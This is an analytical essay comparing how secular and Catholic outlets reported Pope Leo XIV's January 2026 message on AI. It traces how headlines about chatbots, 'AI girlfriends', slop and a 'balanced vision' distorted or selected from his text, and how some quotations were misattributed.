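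Attachment to chatbots takes up about a third of Lamb's article but at most about an eighth of Leo XIV's message, which uses the word "chatbots" three times and "affectionate" once. No short news story can give every theme its proper share, and Lamb's choice would be easy to defend if he had also explained why Leo objects to these machines.

The only harm Lamb describes is to a person's emotional life. He leaves out Leo's argument about the "world of mirrors" and the sentence on damage to society, which Glaze quotes. Without them, the warning in CNN's report is close to an ordinary consumer protection argument that the product may be bad for its users, so governments should regulate it.

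In the paragraph about Garcia, Lamb mentions her son's death and then writes that Leo's message calls on governments and international bodies to act "in this area". A reader could easily conclude that Leo was responding to such deaths. He may have been, since he had met Garcia two months earlier, but he mentions neither her nor suicide, and his warning about chatbots is not limited to children. He says only that the deception is worst for "the most vulnerable".

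Leo did apply the warning to children in March 2026. According to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV warns children should not look to chatbots for friendship* (2026), he wrote that children must not end up believing that chatbots can be "their best friends or the oracle of all knowledge". CNN had therefore picked out a concern that he went on to develop. But the March text, like the January message, warns against treating chatbots as all-knowing as well as against treating them as friends, and Leo fears that they will dull children's intelligence as well as their capacity for relationships.

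## The Daily Mail, OutKick and the “AI girlfriend” headline

CNN's warning applied to anyone who talks to a chatbot. The Daily Mail narrowed it to young men, with a headline in which the Pope pleads with them about fake online girlfriends. The article quotes widely from the message and cites research on chatbots and loneliness, but Leo does not address young men or mention a girlfriend in any of the quotations. OutKick then joked about the idea, and other sites reported it as news.

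### OutKick's column

OutKick covers American sports and culture. Fox Corporation has owned it since 2021, and it became part of Fox News Digital in June 2026 (Fox News, 2026). Fox Ad Solutions, which sells advertising on the site, promotes it as "Smart. Original. Funny. Authentic." and says its audience is 77 percent male.

OutKick's *The Pope Says You Should Stop Talking To Your AI Girlfriend* is a comic column of a few hundred words. The joke is that a pope has to deal with this subject at all. The writer starts with the film *Conclave* and is sure that AI girlfriends were not on Leo's mind as the cardinals' final votes came in. Later he imagines the Pope preparing his remarks while also getting ready for a fantasy baseball draft. The writer agrees with Leo and hopes people will go back to "dating real humans".

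He quotes Leo three times. The longest quotation, which he credits to the Daily Mail, joins two sentences of the message, with an ellipsis in place of the "world of mirrors" between them. In it, Leo says that people who replace relationships with AI systems are "robbed of the opportunity to encounter others", who are always different from themselves. The quotation still contains the core of Leo's objection to machines that simulate a relationship, so OutKick's readers learned more about the Pope's reasoning on this point than readers of Lamb's CNN report did.

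The two shorter quotations are less reliable. "Overly-affectionate chatbots" is closer to CNN's headline than to the official English text, which uses "excessively". The other, the line about technology serving the human person, began as a Vatican News headline.

The column is undated but was probably written in the last days of January or soon afterwards. Its long quotation closely follows the official English translation, which was online by 26 January. The writer also says the fantasy baseball draft is a couple of months away, and most leagues hold theirs in March. He cites the Daily Mail article, so that appeared before the column. If he copied the quotation as the newspaper printed it, the Daily Mail also used the official English, and so probably published after CNN, whose quotations follow the Italian.

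### How the joke became news

*Pope Leo warns men to stop talking with AI chatbot girlfriends*, from the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News, contains no jokes and opens by stating as fact that the Pope has warned men not to fall for chatbot girlfriends. It then gives long quotations from the message, most of them accurate, on social damage, the world of mirrors and the "omniscient 'friend'". None of them mentions men or girlfriends, so the headline doesn't match the quotations, as in the Daily Mail article.

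Dunya News also changed the meaning of two quotations by moving them. According to the full headline, men must stop talking to these girlfriends or face "painful consequences", as if Leo were threatening them. In the message, Leo XIV writes that the painful consequences can come from technology that "exploits our need for relationships".

In the other quotation, Leo criticises "these algorithms", meaning those of social media. Dunya News placed the quotation directly after a sentence about AI systems that catalogue people's thoughts, which makes him seem to be describing chatbots.

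The girlfriend warning later appeared as background in a story on another subject. *Pope Leo XIV implores Catholic priests not to use AI*, published on the email and news portal GMX, reports that Leo told the clergy of Rome to write their own sermons. It adds that he "warned men not to form emotional attachments to chatbot 'girlfriends'" earlier in the year. The story gives Leo's age as 70, so it dates from before his birthday in mid-September 2026. Readers could easily take the quotation marks around "girlfriends" to mean that Leo used the word.

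Dunya News and GMX probably drew on the same article, since both cut Leo's words in the same way. Both quote him as saying that faces and voices are sacred and, immediately afterwards, that digital technology threatens pillars of human civilisation. In the message these sentences are two paragraphs apart, and the second begins "If we fail in this task of preservation". Both sites dropped that condition, which turned a warning about what might happen into a statement that it is happening.

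IBTimes UK may also have used that source for its article on "AI lovers". All three sites cut Leo's sentence about distinguishing people from bots at the same point, just before "virtual influencers". But IBTimes UK doesn't limit the warning to men. It describes chatbots luring "the lonely" into fake romance, and it correctly links Leo's criticism of algorithms to social media.

None of these three items credits the Daily Mail, so the girlfriend wording may not have a single origin. Charisma, an American magazine for Pentecostal and charismatic Christians, ran a similar story about a growing "Love Bot" crisis, citing The Hill, a political news outlet in Washington.

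Ground News, a service that groups coverage of the same event, lists Charisma's article on a page titled *The Pope Says You Should Stop Talking To Your AI Girlfriend*, a headline taken from OutKick. The page also lists the Catholic News Service report, which opens with human creativity and critical thinking. Someone skimming the page could easily assume that this report was about AI girlfriends too.

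### From regulating chatbots to advising men

The GMX sentence contains all the changes made in the girlfriend version. It closely resembles Leo XIV's line that "appropriate regulation can protect individuals from forming emotional attachments to chatbots", but replaces the individuals with men and the chatbots with girlfriends. It also omits regulation and presents the Pope as telling users how to behave.

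Nothing in the message explains the focus on men, since Leo greets his readers as "brothers and sisters". Journalists could point to the well-known case of Sewell Setzer, a boy in love with a chatbot, but one of the two engagements Glaze described for Dexerto was a woman's. The OutKick column mentions "dudes", perhaps because the site's audience is largely male, though its headline addresses the reader as "you".

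The move from friendship to romance has more basis in the text, because Leo warns that chatbots can occupy "our sphere of intimacy". In English, "intimacy" often suggests sex or romance, but Leo uses it more broadly. He later writes that deepfakes violate people's "privacy and intimacy", where the word plainly means private life. A chatbot can enter someone's private life as a lover, confidant or adviser, and the relationship Leo names is friendship.

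Religion Unplugged's *Pope Leo Tackles Bots, Belief And Faith In The Digital Age* treats romance as one subject among several. In it, the religion columnist Terry Mattingly writes that AI entrepreneurs offer people "digital friends, oracles, lovers, counselors and teachers". He then quotes Leo at length on deception and the effort of thinking.

The omission of Leo's call for regulation matters most, because it shifts responsibility from lawmakers to users. Leo's remedy for emotional attachment to chatbots is regulation. He tells nobody to stop using them, and he uses the word "stop" only once, to say that the task is not to stop digital innovation. OutKick and Dunya News both report that he told people to stop talking to their AI girlfriends. Dunya News mentions regulation only at the end, as something Pope Francis wanted, so its readers might well conclude that Leo, unlike Francis, was asking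 for self-control rather than laws.

However, Leo also writes that "no one can elude personal responsibility" for the future, so advice to users is compatible with the message. But it is a poor summary of what he wants done about chatbots.

### The case for the girlfriend headline

Romantic chatbots are nevertheless an obvious example of what worries Leo. A chatbot sold as a girlfriend is affectionate by design, available at any hour, and enters a part of life that people normally share with very few others. His sentence about the "sphere of intimacy" seems clearly to cover such a product.

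Catholic writers made the same link. Before Leo's encyclical came out, a columnist for Angelus News, the publication of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles, hoped that any teaching of his on AI would begin with people who treat chatbots as capable of intimate connection, whether as romantic partners or as friends, therapists and spiritual guides.

Brennan (2026) applied the encyclical directly to romance in *AI 'partners' are perfect. That's not what God intended for us*. He tells of a Los Angeles professor whose students asked to bring their partners to a meeting about class schedules, then arrived with AI-generated ones on their laptops and tablets. The women's partners were handsome and attentive, and the men's were compliant. Brennan heard the story from a friend, who heard it from his barber, who heard it from the professor, so it isn't evidence of how common such partners are.

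Brennan also tells his readers that the encyclical is more about geopolitics than about personal habits with AI, so they can see that the link to romantic partners is his own. The Daily Mail and Dunya News instead presented an application of Leo's teaching as something he had said. OutKick's headline makes the same claim, but few people would read that column as a record of the Pope's words.

Leo later gave personal advice similar to the OutKick columnist's plea for people to meet each other offline. *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome* (Collins, 2026) reports that he spoke to young people at a parish in Rome on 29 November 2026. He was worried by a statistic about how many young people call a chatbot their best friend. "We are deceiving ourselves," he told them, and said that their real friends were the other young people there, who were also looking for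 human relationships. He said a true friend accepts you as you are "but also invites you to grow". Unlike the columnist, though, Leo was talking about friendship, and he was addressing young women as well as young men.

OutKick also reached people who would probably never open a Vatican document. Fox News counted 21 million devices visiting the site in May 2026, a monthly record and 34 percent more than in April. Those figures are from several months after the column and don't show how many people read it. Sports fans who clicked on the joke still got a mostly accurate quotation about why other people matter.

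### What the readers were not told

OutKick's column leaves out much of the message, though a short comic piece could hardly cover it all. More seriously, it never mentions the companies that make chatbots. The writer says technology has left many people unable to communicate properly unless they are online, "so, they turn to AI". He treats the AI girlfriend as a bad habit that the user could drop. In Leo's view, the product has deceived the user, and its makers are responsible for how they designed it.

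The difference affects the remedy. If the problem is men who won't date, the remedy is to tell them to go out more, and legislators have nothing to do. That advice would do little to help the parents of a 14-year-old who had fallen in love with a chatbot. They would find it more useful to know that the Pope wanted regulation to protect people from such attachments, which neither OutKick nor Dunya News reported.

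The Daily Mail and Dunya News articles both quote far more of the message than their headlines suggest, so people who read on could correct part of the impression the headlines gave. In the message, Leo asks media companies to earn public trust through "accuracy and transparency" instead of chasing engagement. He never mentioned girlfriends, so a headline about them falls short of that standard.

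## PC Gamer and the reading as an attack on “AI slop”

The computer games magazine and website PC Gamer took its headline from a different part of the January message, the paragraph on AI and creative work. *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs* describes Leo XIV as confronting a "slop-mad world", and the writer is delighted to have him as an ally.

Slop is an old word for kitchen waste fed to pigs. In the 2020s internet users began to apply it to text, pictures, music and video made with generative AI, much as people had earlier called junk email "spam". It usually implies that someone made the material in bulk, with little care, to earn money or to deceive. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025, so by January 2026 a magazine could put it in a headline without explaining it. The word is more an insult than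 a category, and some people use it to criticize poor quality, others a lack of effort or meaning.

### The January article

Joshua Wolens, who wrote the PC Gamer article, has also written for Vice and the Financial Times, according to his PC Gamer author page, *Joshua Wolens*. The article probably came out between 26 and 30 January, because it quotes the official English text, which was online by the 26th, and chobeat, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, had linked to the article by about the 30th in the post *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs*.

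The headline borrows from the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus says he has come to bring not peace but a sword. The line below it, "Never thought I'd die fighting side-by-side with the Pope", adapts a dwarf's remark about an elf in the *Lord of the Rings* films. Wolens keeps this tone throughout. He writes that there are "many possible qualms" about the Catholic Church, but Leo has "hit the nail on the head". One picture, captioned "God help us", shows Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, in front of the words "AI is everywhere".

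The article discusses loneliness before art. Wolens calls AI "relationship methadone", after the drug prescribed as a substitute for heroin. He adds that there seems to be a new story every week about "desperate, lonely people" whom AI has driven to delusion, though he doesn't cite any. He quotes Leo on systems that simulate empathy and friendship, but leaves out the sentence about "affectionate" chatbots that CNN had focused on in its report.

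Wolens then quotes the paragraph on creative work in full and suggests giving the Pope a PC Gamer column. In his reading, Leo objects to AI-generated art because it takes the human, and with it the divine, out of human interaction. He writes that someone who plays an AI game or watches an AI film isn't meeting another mind, and compares the experience to sucking on "a long and dirty hose". The games are Wolens's addition, since Leo mentions only texts, music and videos.

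More than two fifths of the article's roughly 690 words are Leo's. Every quotation matches the official English text, which is not true of the Daily Mail's or OutKick's coverage. The mistakes are in Wolens's own text. Wolens says that the alternate realities AI creates cause polarisation, but Leo blames polarisation on social media algorithms and worries that fabricated realities will leave people unable to tell fact from fiction. Wolens also describes the message, presumably as a joke, as coming "ex cathedra", a term for infallible definitions.

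The headline is less reliable. It describes an attack on "AI oligarchs", but Wolens skips the closest thing to one in the message, the paragraph about the "handful of companies" behind AI. In that paragraph Leo criticizes an oligopoly of firms, whereas an oligarch is a rich person with political power. CNN told its readers more about these companies, even though its headline mentioned chatbots. PC Gamer's headline also says that, according to Leo, AI *is* "turning people into passive consumers of unthought thoughts". In the message, Leo describes a risk that AI products will replace much of the creative industry, which would have this effect.

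Late in its article, PC Gamer quotes Leo's statement that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", and his hope that people can make these tools their allies. A reader who had seen only the headline, with its sword, would not expect that. Wolens then summarises Leo's three pillars of responsibility, cooperation and education, and ends with "Well, that would take a miracle." He accepts Leo's account of the problem but doubts the remedy, while Leo writes that the alliance "is possible".

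### Why good machine-made art would not satisfy Leo

"Slop" implies that AI-made songs and films are bad, which Leo never says in his paragraph. In the Italian text from the Holy See (2026), he calls them anonymous and says they lack love and authorship. Wolens, following the official English, quotes "ownership" instead of "authorship". Leo's objection applies even if the work is clever or beautiful. His complaint that machines use masterpieces as "training grounds" is likewise about what happens to the originals, however good the imitations are.

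Wolens stops quoting just before the paragraph in which Leo XIV gives his main reason. Leo writes there that the question is not "what machines can or will be able to do" but what people can achieve by growing in humanity and knowledge. He says that people have always wanted the fruits of knowledge without the work, and that those who surrender their imagination to machines bury their talents. On this view, a person who has a machine write a poem misses whatever they would have learned by writing it, even if the machine's poem is better. If anything, better machines make the problem worse by making it more tempting to give up the effort.

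Leo's other reason follows from his opening argument about faces and voices. If communication is an encounter between people, a song with no singer gives the listener no one to encounter. Wolens understood this, and his explanation of the Pope's case against AI art is closer to the message than the headline is. But his image of the dirty hose conveys the same disgust as the word "slop".

Leo put the point more plainly in October 2026, in *To the Artists participating in the Meeting promoted by the Dicastery* (Leo XIV, 2026). He told a group of artists and curators that the difference between art and what a machine generates is "ontological", meaning that it lies in what each thing is, and that it exists "even before an aesthetic one". By this standard, a machine-generated picture would be a different kind of thing from a great painting even if nobody could tell them apart. Quality also matters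 to Leo to some extent. In the same speech he warned of homogenisation and said that search engines "merely return what already exists", which is nearer to the usual complaint about slop.

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and an undersecretary of the Vatican department that organised the meeting, had already applied this idea to a specific case. In the July/August 2026 issue of Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, he considers a question that Henry Kissinger and two co-authors asked in 2021: if an AI wrote the best screenplay of the year, should it win the Oscar? Spadaro grants that the screenplay could be "faultless, even moving", but denies that it would be art, because a work of art carries someone's life in it and a work generated by an algorithm "risks nothing, loses nothing". He quotes Leo's "unthought thoughts" sentence in support. The essay is mostly about Leo's encyclical, and the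 argument about risk is largely Spadaro's own, but it shows how a Vatican official could read the January passage without taking it as a complaint about quality.

The slop complaint is therefore milder than Leo's objection in one respect, because it doesn't apply to AI-made work that turns out well. It also depends on the state of the technology, so a critic who objects only to slop will have no objection once the output improves. Leo's objection would still apply, but it depends on the further premise that it matters whether a person made the work. Someone who judges a novel or a game purely by what is on the page or screen has no reason to accept that premise.

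The two complaints overlap. Leo would largely agree with people who use "slop" to criticize work without effort or meaning. But he also accepts that AI can help with communication tasks, and he calls for "wise use" of powerful tools. He doesn't say how much help an artist can take from a machine before the work stops being the artist's own, which is a practical question for any game studio that uses AI for rough drafts.

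### Why a games magazine covered a papal message

Wolens describes Leo as a "remarkably familiar presence" in PC Gamer, and the magazine's interest in popes and AI goes back at least to 2023. That year, Rich Stanton wrote about an upcoming message from Pope Francis in *God help us*, a headline similar to the later caption under Lisa Su. He mistakenly dated the Church's World Day of Peace, which is on 1 January, to 21 September, the United Nations' peace day.

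When Leo was elected in May 2025 and linked his choice of name to AI, Stanton reported it in PC Gamer's *The new Pope picked his name for 'the defense of human dignity'* and looked forward to seeing OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, "subtly dissed in Latin". Later that year he covered Leo's refusal to allow a virtual pope in PC Gamer's *Pope Leo refuses to authorise an AI Pope*, and ended by saying that he was not about to convert but was "certainly listening". His colleague Jess Kinghorn used almost the same joke on another story, listed on PC Gamer's topic page *The Pope*. Wolens was therefore drawing on a running joke in which irreligious games writers find themselves agreeing with the Pope. The joke later spread well beyond games. Fauria (2026), in *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*, reported for the Associated Press on young atheists who admired Leo's position on AI.

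Game developers had their own reasons to welcome an attack on AI-made art. The Game Developers Conference, a large trade event, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry before its March 2026 meeting. GDC (2026) found that 52 percent thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30 percent a year earlier and 18 percent the year before that. Only 7 percent thought the effect was positive. Artists (64 percent) and designers and writers (63 percent), whose work is closest to what Leo describes, were the most hostile. More than a third of respondents nevertheless used generative AI in their jobs, mostly for research and brainstorming.

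The rise since 2024 may be slightly less steep than it looks. GDC warns in its full report, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), that changes to the survey make it hard to compare years. It had tried to reach a broader range of people, including marketers and executives. But executives and business staff tend to think better of AI than artists do, so the change probably didn't exaggerate the hostility.

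In the same survey, 28 percent said they had been laid off in the past two years, though GDC does not attribute the layoffs to AI. Students named displacement by AI as one of their worries about finding work. Leo's fear that the creative industry could be "dismantled" described something these respondents could imagine happening to them.

Some of the survey comments have little to do with quality. Wccftech, a technology and games site, quotes a developer in Ukraine who says "AI is theft" and adds, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." The developer is presumably objecting to AI systems being trained on other people's work, which is close to Leo's complaint about masterpieces. TechSpot quotes another developer who would rather "quit the industry than use generative AI". Better AI output would not address the first developer's complaint and might not change the second developer's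 mind.

Evidence about players is more anecdotal. Headlines in PC Gamer report that Fortnite players accused the game of using AI-generated art, with one player declaring "I'm done with this game". In another headline, Jervis Johnson, who created the tabletop game Blood Bowl, supports a ban on AI by its publisher, Games Workshop, because AI "allows you to be a bit lazy". His objection, like Leo's, is about effort. In April 2026, according to PC Gamer's *News archive* (2026), the community director of the online game Warframe promised that nothing in its games would be AI-generated, "ever". The studio presumably thought players wanted to hear this. The headlines don't show how many players feel this way, but they do show that PC Gamer's editors considered the subject worth regular coverage before and after the Pope's message.

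### How "slop" became something the Pope had said

In January the word "slop" appeared only in Wolens's headline, as the magazine's own description of the world Leo was addressing. Kinghorn returned to the message in May, when the encyclical came out, in PC Gamer's *'Technology is never neutral'* (2026). Kinghorn, an atheist, welcomes the Pope as "another AI-sceptic ally" and reports that in January Leo "said that AI-generated slop risks dismantling human creative industries". The rest of the sentence quotes Leo accurately, but a reader would naturally assume that he had complained about slop, perhaps using that word.

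Kinghorn puts no quotation marks around "slop", so this is a loose paraphrase rather than a false quotation. But it changes the cause of the danger. Leo writes that AI systems have "increasingly taken control of the production" of texts, music and videos, and that this puts human creative work at risk. By that reasoning, a machine that takes over composing threatens a composer, especially if it composes well. In Kinghorn's version the threat is bad material, which an AI company could answer by promising a better model.

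PC Gamer had made Leo's words sound harsher before. In the headline of Stanton's 2025 article on the virtual pope, Leo calls AI "an empty, cold shell", but in the interview the article quotes, he was describing what *science* could become. PC Gamer also reports that he was not against new technology.

Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site with the same owner as PC Gamer, interpreted the October speech to artists similarly. In *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'*, Scott Younker writes that Leo "keeps making strong, welcome choices" about AI, and the headline refers to his "anti-AI stance". Leo said in the speech that people urgently need to distinguish human art from what machines produce, but he did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

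## Catholic news agencies, Vatican media and the “balanced vision” of AI

Catholic news agencies write mainly for diocesan papers and Church websites, whose readers may want to know everything the Pope wrote. Their reports on the January message are long, quote heavily and touch on most of its subjects. Catholic News Service, OSV News, SIR and the magazine Omnes all focused their headlines and openings on something other than chatbots. In March, Vatican News published an essay by the Spanish novelist Javier Cercas, who credited Leo with avoiding both panic and blind enthusiasm about AI.

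### What the agencies put first

The Catholic News Service report, which USCCB carried, says in its headline that real human beings, not AI, should conduct communication. Leo doesn't go that far, and the report quotes him accepting that AI can help with "tasks related to communication". He comes closest to the headline near the end, with the sentence "We need faces and voices to speak for people again."

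The agency's reporter then concentrates on thinking and creative work, but misstates one of Leo's points. The reporter describes the heart of the problem as a temptation to accept the fruits of knowledge without being "an integral part of the technological process". Leo was writing about people who want knowledge without commitment, research or personal responsibility. His complaint would apply equally to a student who copies an essay from a book, and has nothing to do with taking part in the development of technology.

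OSV News, an American Catholic agency, treated the message as a plan for the years ahead. In *Pope Leo gives programmatic message on AI*, its international editor, Guzik, compares the message to Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on wages, property and workers' associations. Catholic Review (2026) reprinted her article on 26 January under another headline.

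The comparison is only partly right for the January message. Leo XIV mentions the industrial revolution, but to argue that people now need digital literacy as they once needed to learn to read. He doesn't cite Leo XIII, and he says almost nothing about work apart from the threat to creative industries and the rights of journalists and other creators. But Guzik was right to expect more, since Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

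Guzik clearly admires the Pope. She writes that he "challenged AI moguls and Silicon Valley", although the passage she then quotes is a fairly gentle appeal to platform executives to think of the common good as they think of their own children. She ends by noting that *Time* magazine included Leo among the leading "thinkers" on AI, and predicts that he will not disappoint.

She also quotes Leo as saying of faces and voices, "They are described as unique expressions of a person's identity". This sentence is not in the message, and the words "They are described as" suggest that it came from someone's summary. Like the Vatican News headline that other outlets quoted as Leo's own words, it is close to his meaning, since he writes that faces and voices reveal a person's "unrepeatable identity".

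SIR, the Italian bishops' agency, took its headline from the argument that Catholic writers liked best. *The challenge posed by artificial intelligence is not technological, but anthropological* adds "posed by artificial intelligence" to Leo's sentence inside the quotation marks, which makes the sentence clear to someone who has not read the message. The article opens with another of his sentences, "Face and voice are sacred", then follows the message's order, from God's creation of human beings to social media, chatbots and the three pillars. Of the four reports, it best shows how the argument fits together, in only seven paragraphs.

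*What does the Pope propose in the face of the risks* (Otamendi, 2026), published in the Spanish Catholic magazine Omnes, presents twelve numbered ideas from the message, mostly in Leo's words, and directs readers to the full text. Otamendi writes that the message could be covered in three paragraphs, but that given its scope this "would be a fraud".

His list covers journalism, corporate power and education well, but the danger in its first heading is a failure "to take care of digital technology", while Leo warns of a failure to preserve faces and voices. This may be a translation error, since the English version is clumsy elsewhere too.

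### Which of them mentioned affectionate chatbots

None of Otamendi's twelve ideas is about chatbots. He goes straight from AI-made music and writing to fabricated realities, skipping the two paragraphs in between, which contain the "affectionate" sentence and the "world of mirrors". He does quote Leo on AI as an omniscient "friend", but that passage is about people who let a machine think for them.

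The other agencies all mentioned emotional attachment to chatbots, but each gave only part of what Leo says about it:

| Report | The warning about "affectionate" chatbots | Leo's call for regulation against emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic News Service | Paraphrased in the 19th of 31 paragraphs | No |
| Guzik, OSV News | No | Yes, quoted in full |
| SIR | Quoted in the fourth of seven paragraphs | No |
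| Otamendi, Omnes | No | No |

None of the four includes both the warning and the remedy, although Lamb's CNN report, which was much narrower in other ways, does. Catholic News Service does not mention legislators. SIR and Otamendi mention them only to report that they should ensure respect for human dignity, and both omit Leo's next sentence, which explains what regulation could do about chatbots.

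SIR says Leo pays "particular attention" to chatbots, which is a reasonable description, since they take up about a tenth of the text. Catholic News Service handles the same passage less carefully. Its reporter calls "anthropomorphizing" language models the danger, which suggests that the fault lies with users who imagine a person inside the machine. Leo uses the word for the machine's imitation of human feelings. But the report does include his argument about the world of mirrors, which Lamb left out and which explains why Leo thinks a chatbot is a poor substitute for another person.

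Guzik omits the "affectionate" sentence but tells the story of Megan Garcia and her son. She adds that Garcia prayed during the conclave for a pope who would see unregulated AI as a threat to the Church's mission. Guzik suggests that Garcia and other parents can take encouragement from what Leo asks of developers and legislators, which she quotes. This is a sensible use of the case because she presents the link between Garcia and the message as her own.

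She is less careful about the facts of the case. She writes that a chatbot "groomed" the boy into suicide, but this was an allegation from a lawsuit, and no court had ruled on it. She doesn't mention that Garcia had agreed to settle more than two weeks before the message came out.

One Catholic outlet, La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, did lead with emotional chatbots. Ciacci's article there focused on digital intimacy and authentic love, using a quotation that Leo never wrote. So Catholic and secular journalists did not simply choose different subjects. The agencies were probably less interested in chatbots because they were summarising a papal document for readers who already cared about it, whereas CNN had to interest everyone else.

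### Warning or balance

Catholic outlets also disagreed about how alarmed Leo was. Guzik calls the message a "stark warning". SIGNIS, an international association of Catholic media professionals, uses the same phrase in *The 60th World Day of Social Communications* (2026) and adds that the race towards AI risks "erasing what makes us uniquely human". InfoVaticana calls the message "a clear warning". ACI Africa's *Human Voices and Faces Are Sacred; AI Requires Education and Responsibility* (2026) is milder. It opens by saying that AI can undermine relationships and distort reality "unless" responsibility and education guide it, which is close to the structure of Leo's own argument.

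Vatican institutions preferred the calmer tone. When the Dicastery for Communication announced the theme in September 2025, it wrote of possibilities "unimaginable just a few years ago" and credited the new tools with "efficiency and reach" before turning to what they cannot replace. The Vatican News summary, republished as the Middle East Council of Churches' *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), begins with the importance of making innovation serve people. In Pearls and Irritations' *Artificial intelligence as seen by two popes*, the Vatican official Antonio Spadaro found "no demonisation of progress" in what Francis and Leo had said about AI. The essay covers Leo's first eight months as pope, up to about two weeks before the message.

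L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, reportedly called Leo's position a "balanced vision" of AI, but the author, date and exact wording are uncertain. The phrase would suit Cercas's essay, though the two may be unconnected. *Pope Leo XIV Calls for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a retelling of the essay dated 14 March on the Indian site Catholic Connect, credits Vatican News rather than the newspaper and doesn't use the phrase.

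### Cercas's argument from writing and printing

Cercas is an unusual defender of a pope because he is an atheist. He is best known for *Soldiers of Salamis*, a novel about the Spanish Civil War, and he calls some of his novels true stories. The Royal Spanish Academy elected him in June 2024, according to Euronews (2026). The Vatican already knew him well, as he had travelled to Mongolia with Pope Francis in 2023 and written a book about the trip.

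Catholic Connect paraphrases Cercas throughout, so the exact phrasing may not be his. He begins by admitting that he is no expert on AI. He is struck that people make the same apocalyptic predictions whenever a major new technology arrives, and first cites a story from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people will stop using their memories and rely on what is written down. He also expects writing to damage the bond between teacher and student, and to leave people with "the conceit of wisdom" instead of wisdom itself.

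Printing brought similar fears. Cercas says many people thought that culture would lose its value once it left the libraries and reached a wide public, and that demanding work would be diluted until it disappeared. Later generations said much the same about television, the internet and social media. But writing produced a different kind of culture without destroying the real one, and high culture survived printing. As proof, he says that Shakespeare and Cervantes are not inferior to Homer and Virgil.

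Cercas says people should watch AI's growth carefully, and that its effects will depend on how they and their governments direct and regulate it. The same printing press can produce *Don Quixote* or *Mein Kampf*. He does not blame technology itself, but he denies that it is neutral, because human beings make it and are responsible for the good or harm it does.

Cercas believes that Leo thinks the same way. He argues that the Pope is not "apocalyptic", because Leo doesn't see AI as the source of all or most of humanity's problems or expect it to destroy civilisation. He also argues that Leo is not "integrated", because the Pope doesn't believe that technology can improve life on its own. As evidence, Cercas cites Leo's sentence about embracing opportunities without ignoring risks and Leo's three pillars of responsibility, cooperation and education. Cercas adds that citizens must hold the owners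 and makers of AI to account.

The two labels come from the Italian writer and semiotician Umberto Eco, although the retelling doesn't name him. In *Apocalittici e integrati* (1964), Eco wrote about how critics responded to the comics, pop songs and television programmes of his day. The apocalyptic critics saw mass culture as the end of real culture, while the integrated ones welcomed it because it brought culture to everyone. Eco thought both camps were too general and wanted critics to examine how particular comics and programmes worked.

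### How well the analogy holds

The message supports Cercas's main point. Leo writes that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", and he hopes to make AI an ally, which he would not do if he thought it was simply evil. His most drastic warning, that technology "threatens to alter radically" some pillars of human civilisation, applies only if people fail to preserve faces and voices.

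It is harder to say whether the message is balanced. By a hand count, the two parts on thinking and on simulated relationships, together with the paragraph on the "handful of companies", make up about 41 percent of the official English text, and the proposals under the three pillars make up 35 percent. By that measure, Leo gives almost as much space to remedies as to dangers. But most of the proposals are protections against harm, such as labels, regulation and lessons in checking sources. He names very few benefits. He says that AI can help with communication tasks, that its imitation of human feelings can be entertaining, and that the tools are powerful. The message gives no example of AI helping to cure a patient or helping a student learn.

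The message therefore balances its warnings with remedies much more than with benefits. Cercas obscures this when he explains the "ambivalent nature" of digital innovation as clear benefits and less visible dangers. Leo makes the dangers obvious in the message and mostly leaves the benefits unstated.

It is also easy to be neither apocalyptic nor integrated in Cercas's sense, because hardly anyone thinks that AI causes most of humanity's problems or that it will make life better without any human effort. Eco's own standard is more demanding, and Leo partly meets it by describing separately what social media feeds, chatbots, generated music and deepfakes do to people. But he often returns to writing about "artificial intelligence" as a single thing.

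The story of Thamus is awkward for Cercas because Leo sometimes sounds like the king. Leo warns against treating AI as "an archive of every memory" and fears that people who avoid the effort of thinking will lose the skill. Thamus had nearly the same worry about writing. If later history shows that Thamus was too gloomy about writing, that gives some reason to think Leo is too gloomy about AI.

Thamus was partly right, though. People who can write things down have less need to memorise long poems, and Cercas himself says that writing led to a different kind of culture. The gains were worth the loss, which is a reason for hope about AI but doesn't show that Leo's warning about lost skills is mistaken.

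The analogy is weakest for chatbots. Later in the same dialogue, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when questioned. A chatbot, however, answers questions, adapts to the person asking, can flatter or persuade, and imitates the feelings of a friend. Leo's argument in the second part of the message depends on this difference, so the history of writing and printing offers little guidance about whether he is right.

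The example of *Don Quixote* and *Mein Kampf* has a similar problem. A press prints whatever text the printer gives it, so the harm comes from the choice of text. Leo attributes much of the harm to how the technology is designed, as with social media algorithms. Cercas agrees that the makers are responsible, but when he says that the real issue is how people use technology, he comes close to the view he rejects, that technology is neutral. A user with the best intentions would still be using a product designed to hold their attention.

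Vatican News also had an obvious interest in the essay. It belongs to the Dicastery for Communication, which answers to the Pope, and was unlikely to publish a writer who thought Leo alarmist or naive. Cercas also praises the pontificate as a whole, finding Leo close to Francis in substance but calmer in style, and able to face urgent questions "with courage, clarity, and without prejudice". His reading may still be right, and he could hold views that a Vatican employee might not have been free to hold. But the essay's appearance on Vatican News is not independent evidence that the message is balanced.

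Leo's later remarks are better evidence, and they support Cercas only in part. In a speech on 25 May 2026, the day his encyclical came out, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this with the Church's work for nuclear disarmament. He admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. Few people would talk about writing or the printing press that way, although his point was that any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. He sounded closer to Cercas's description in late September, on a flight from Metz to Rome. According to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he told journalists that he could still "sleep at night" but cautioned them against dismissing warnings about what AI could do to humanity.

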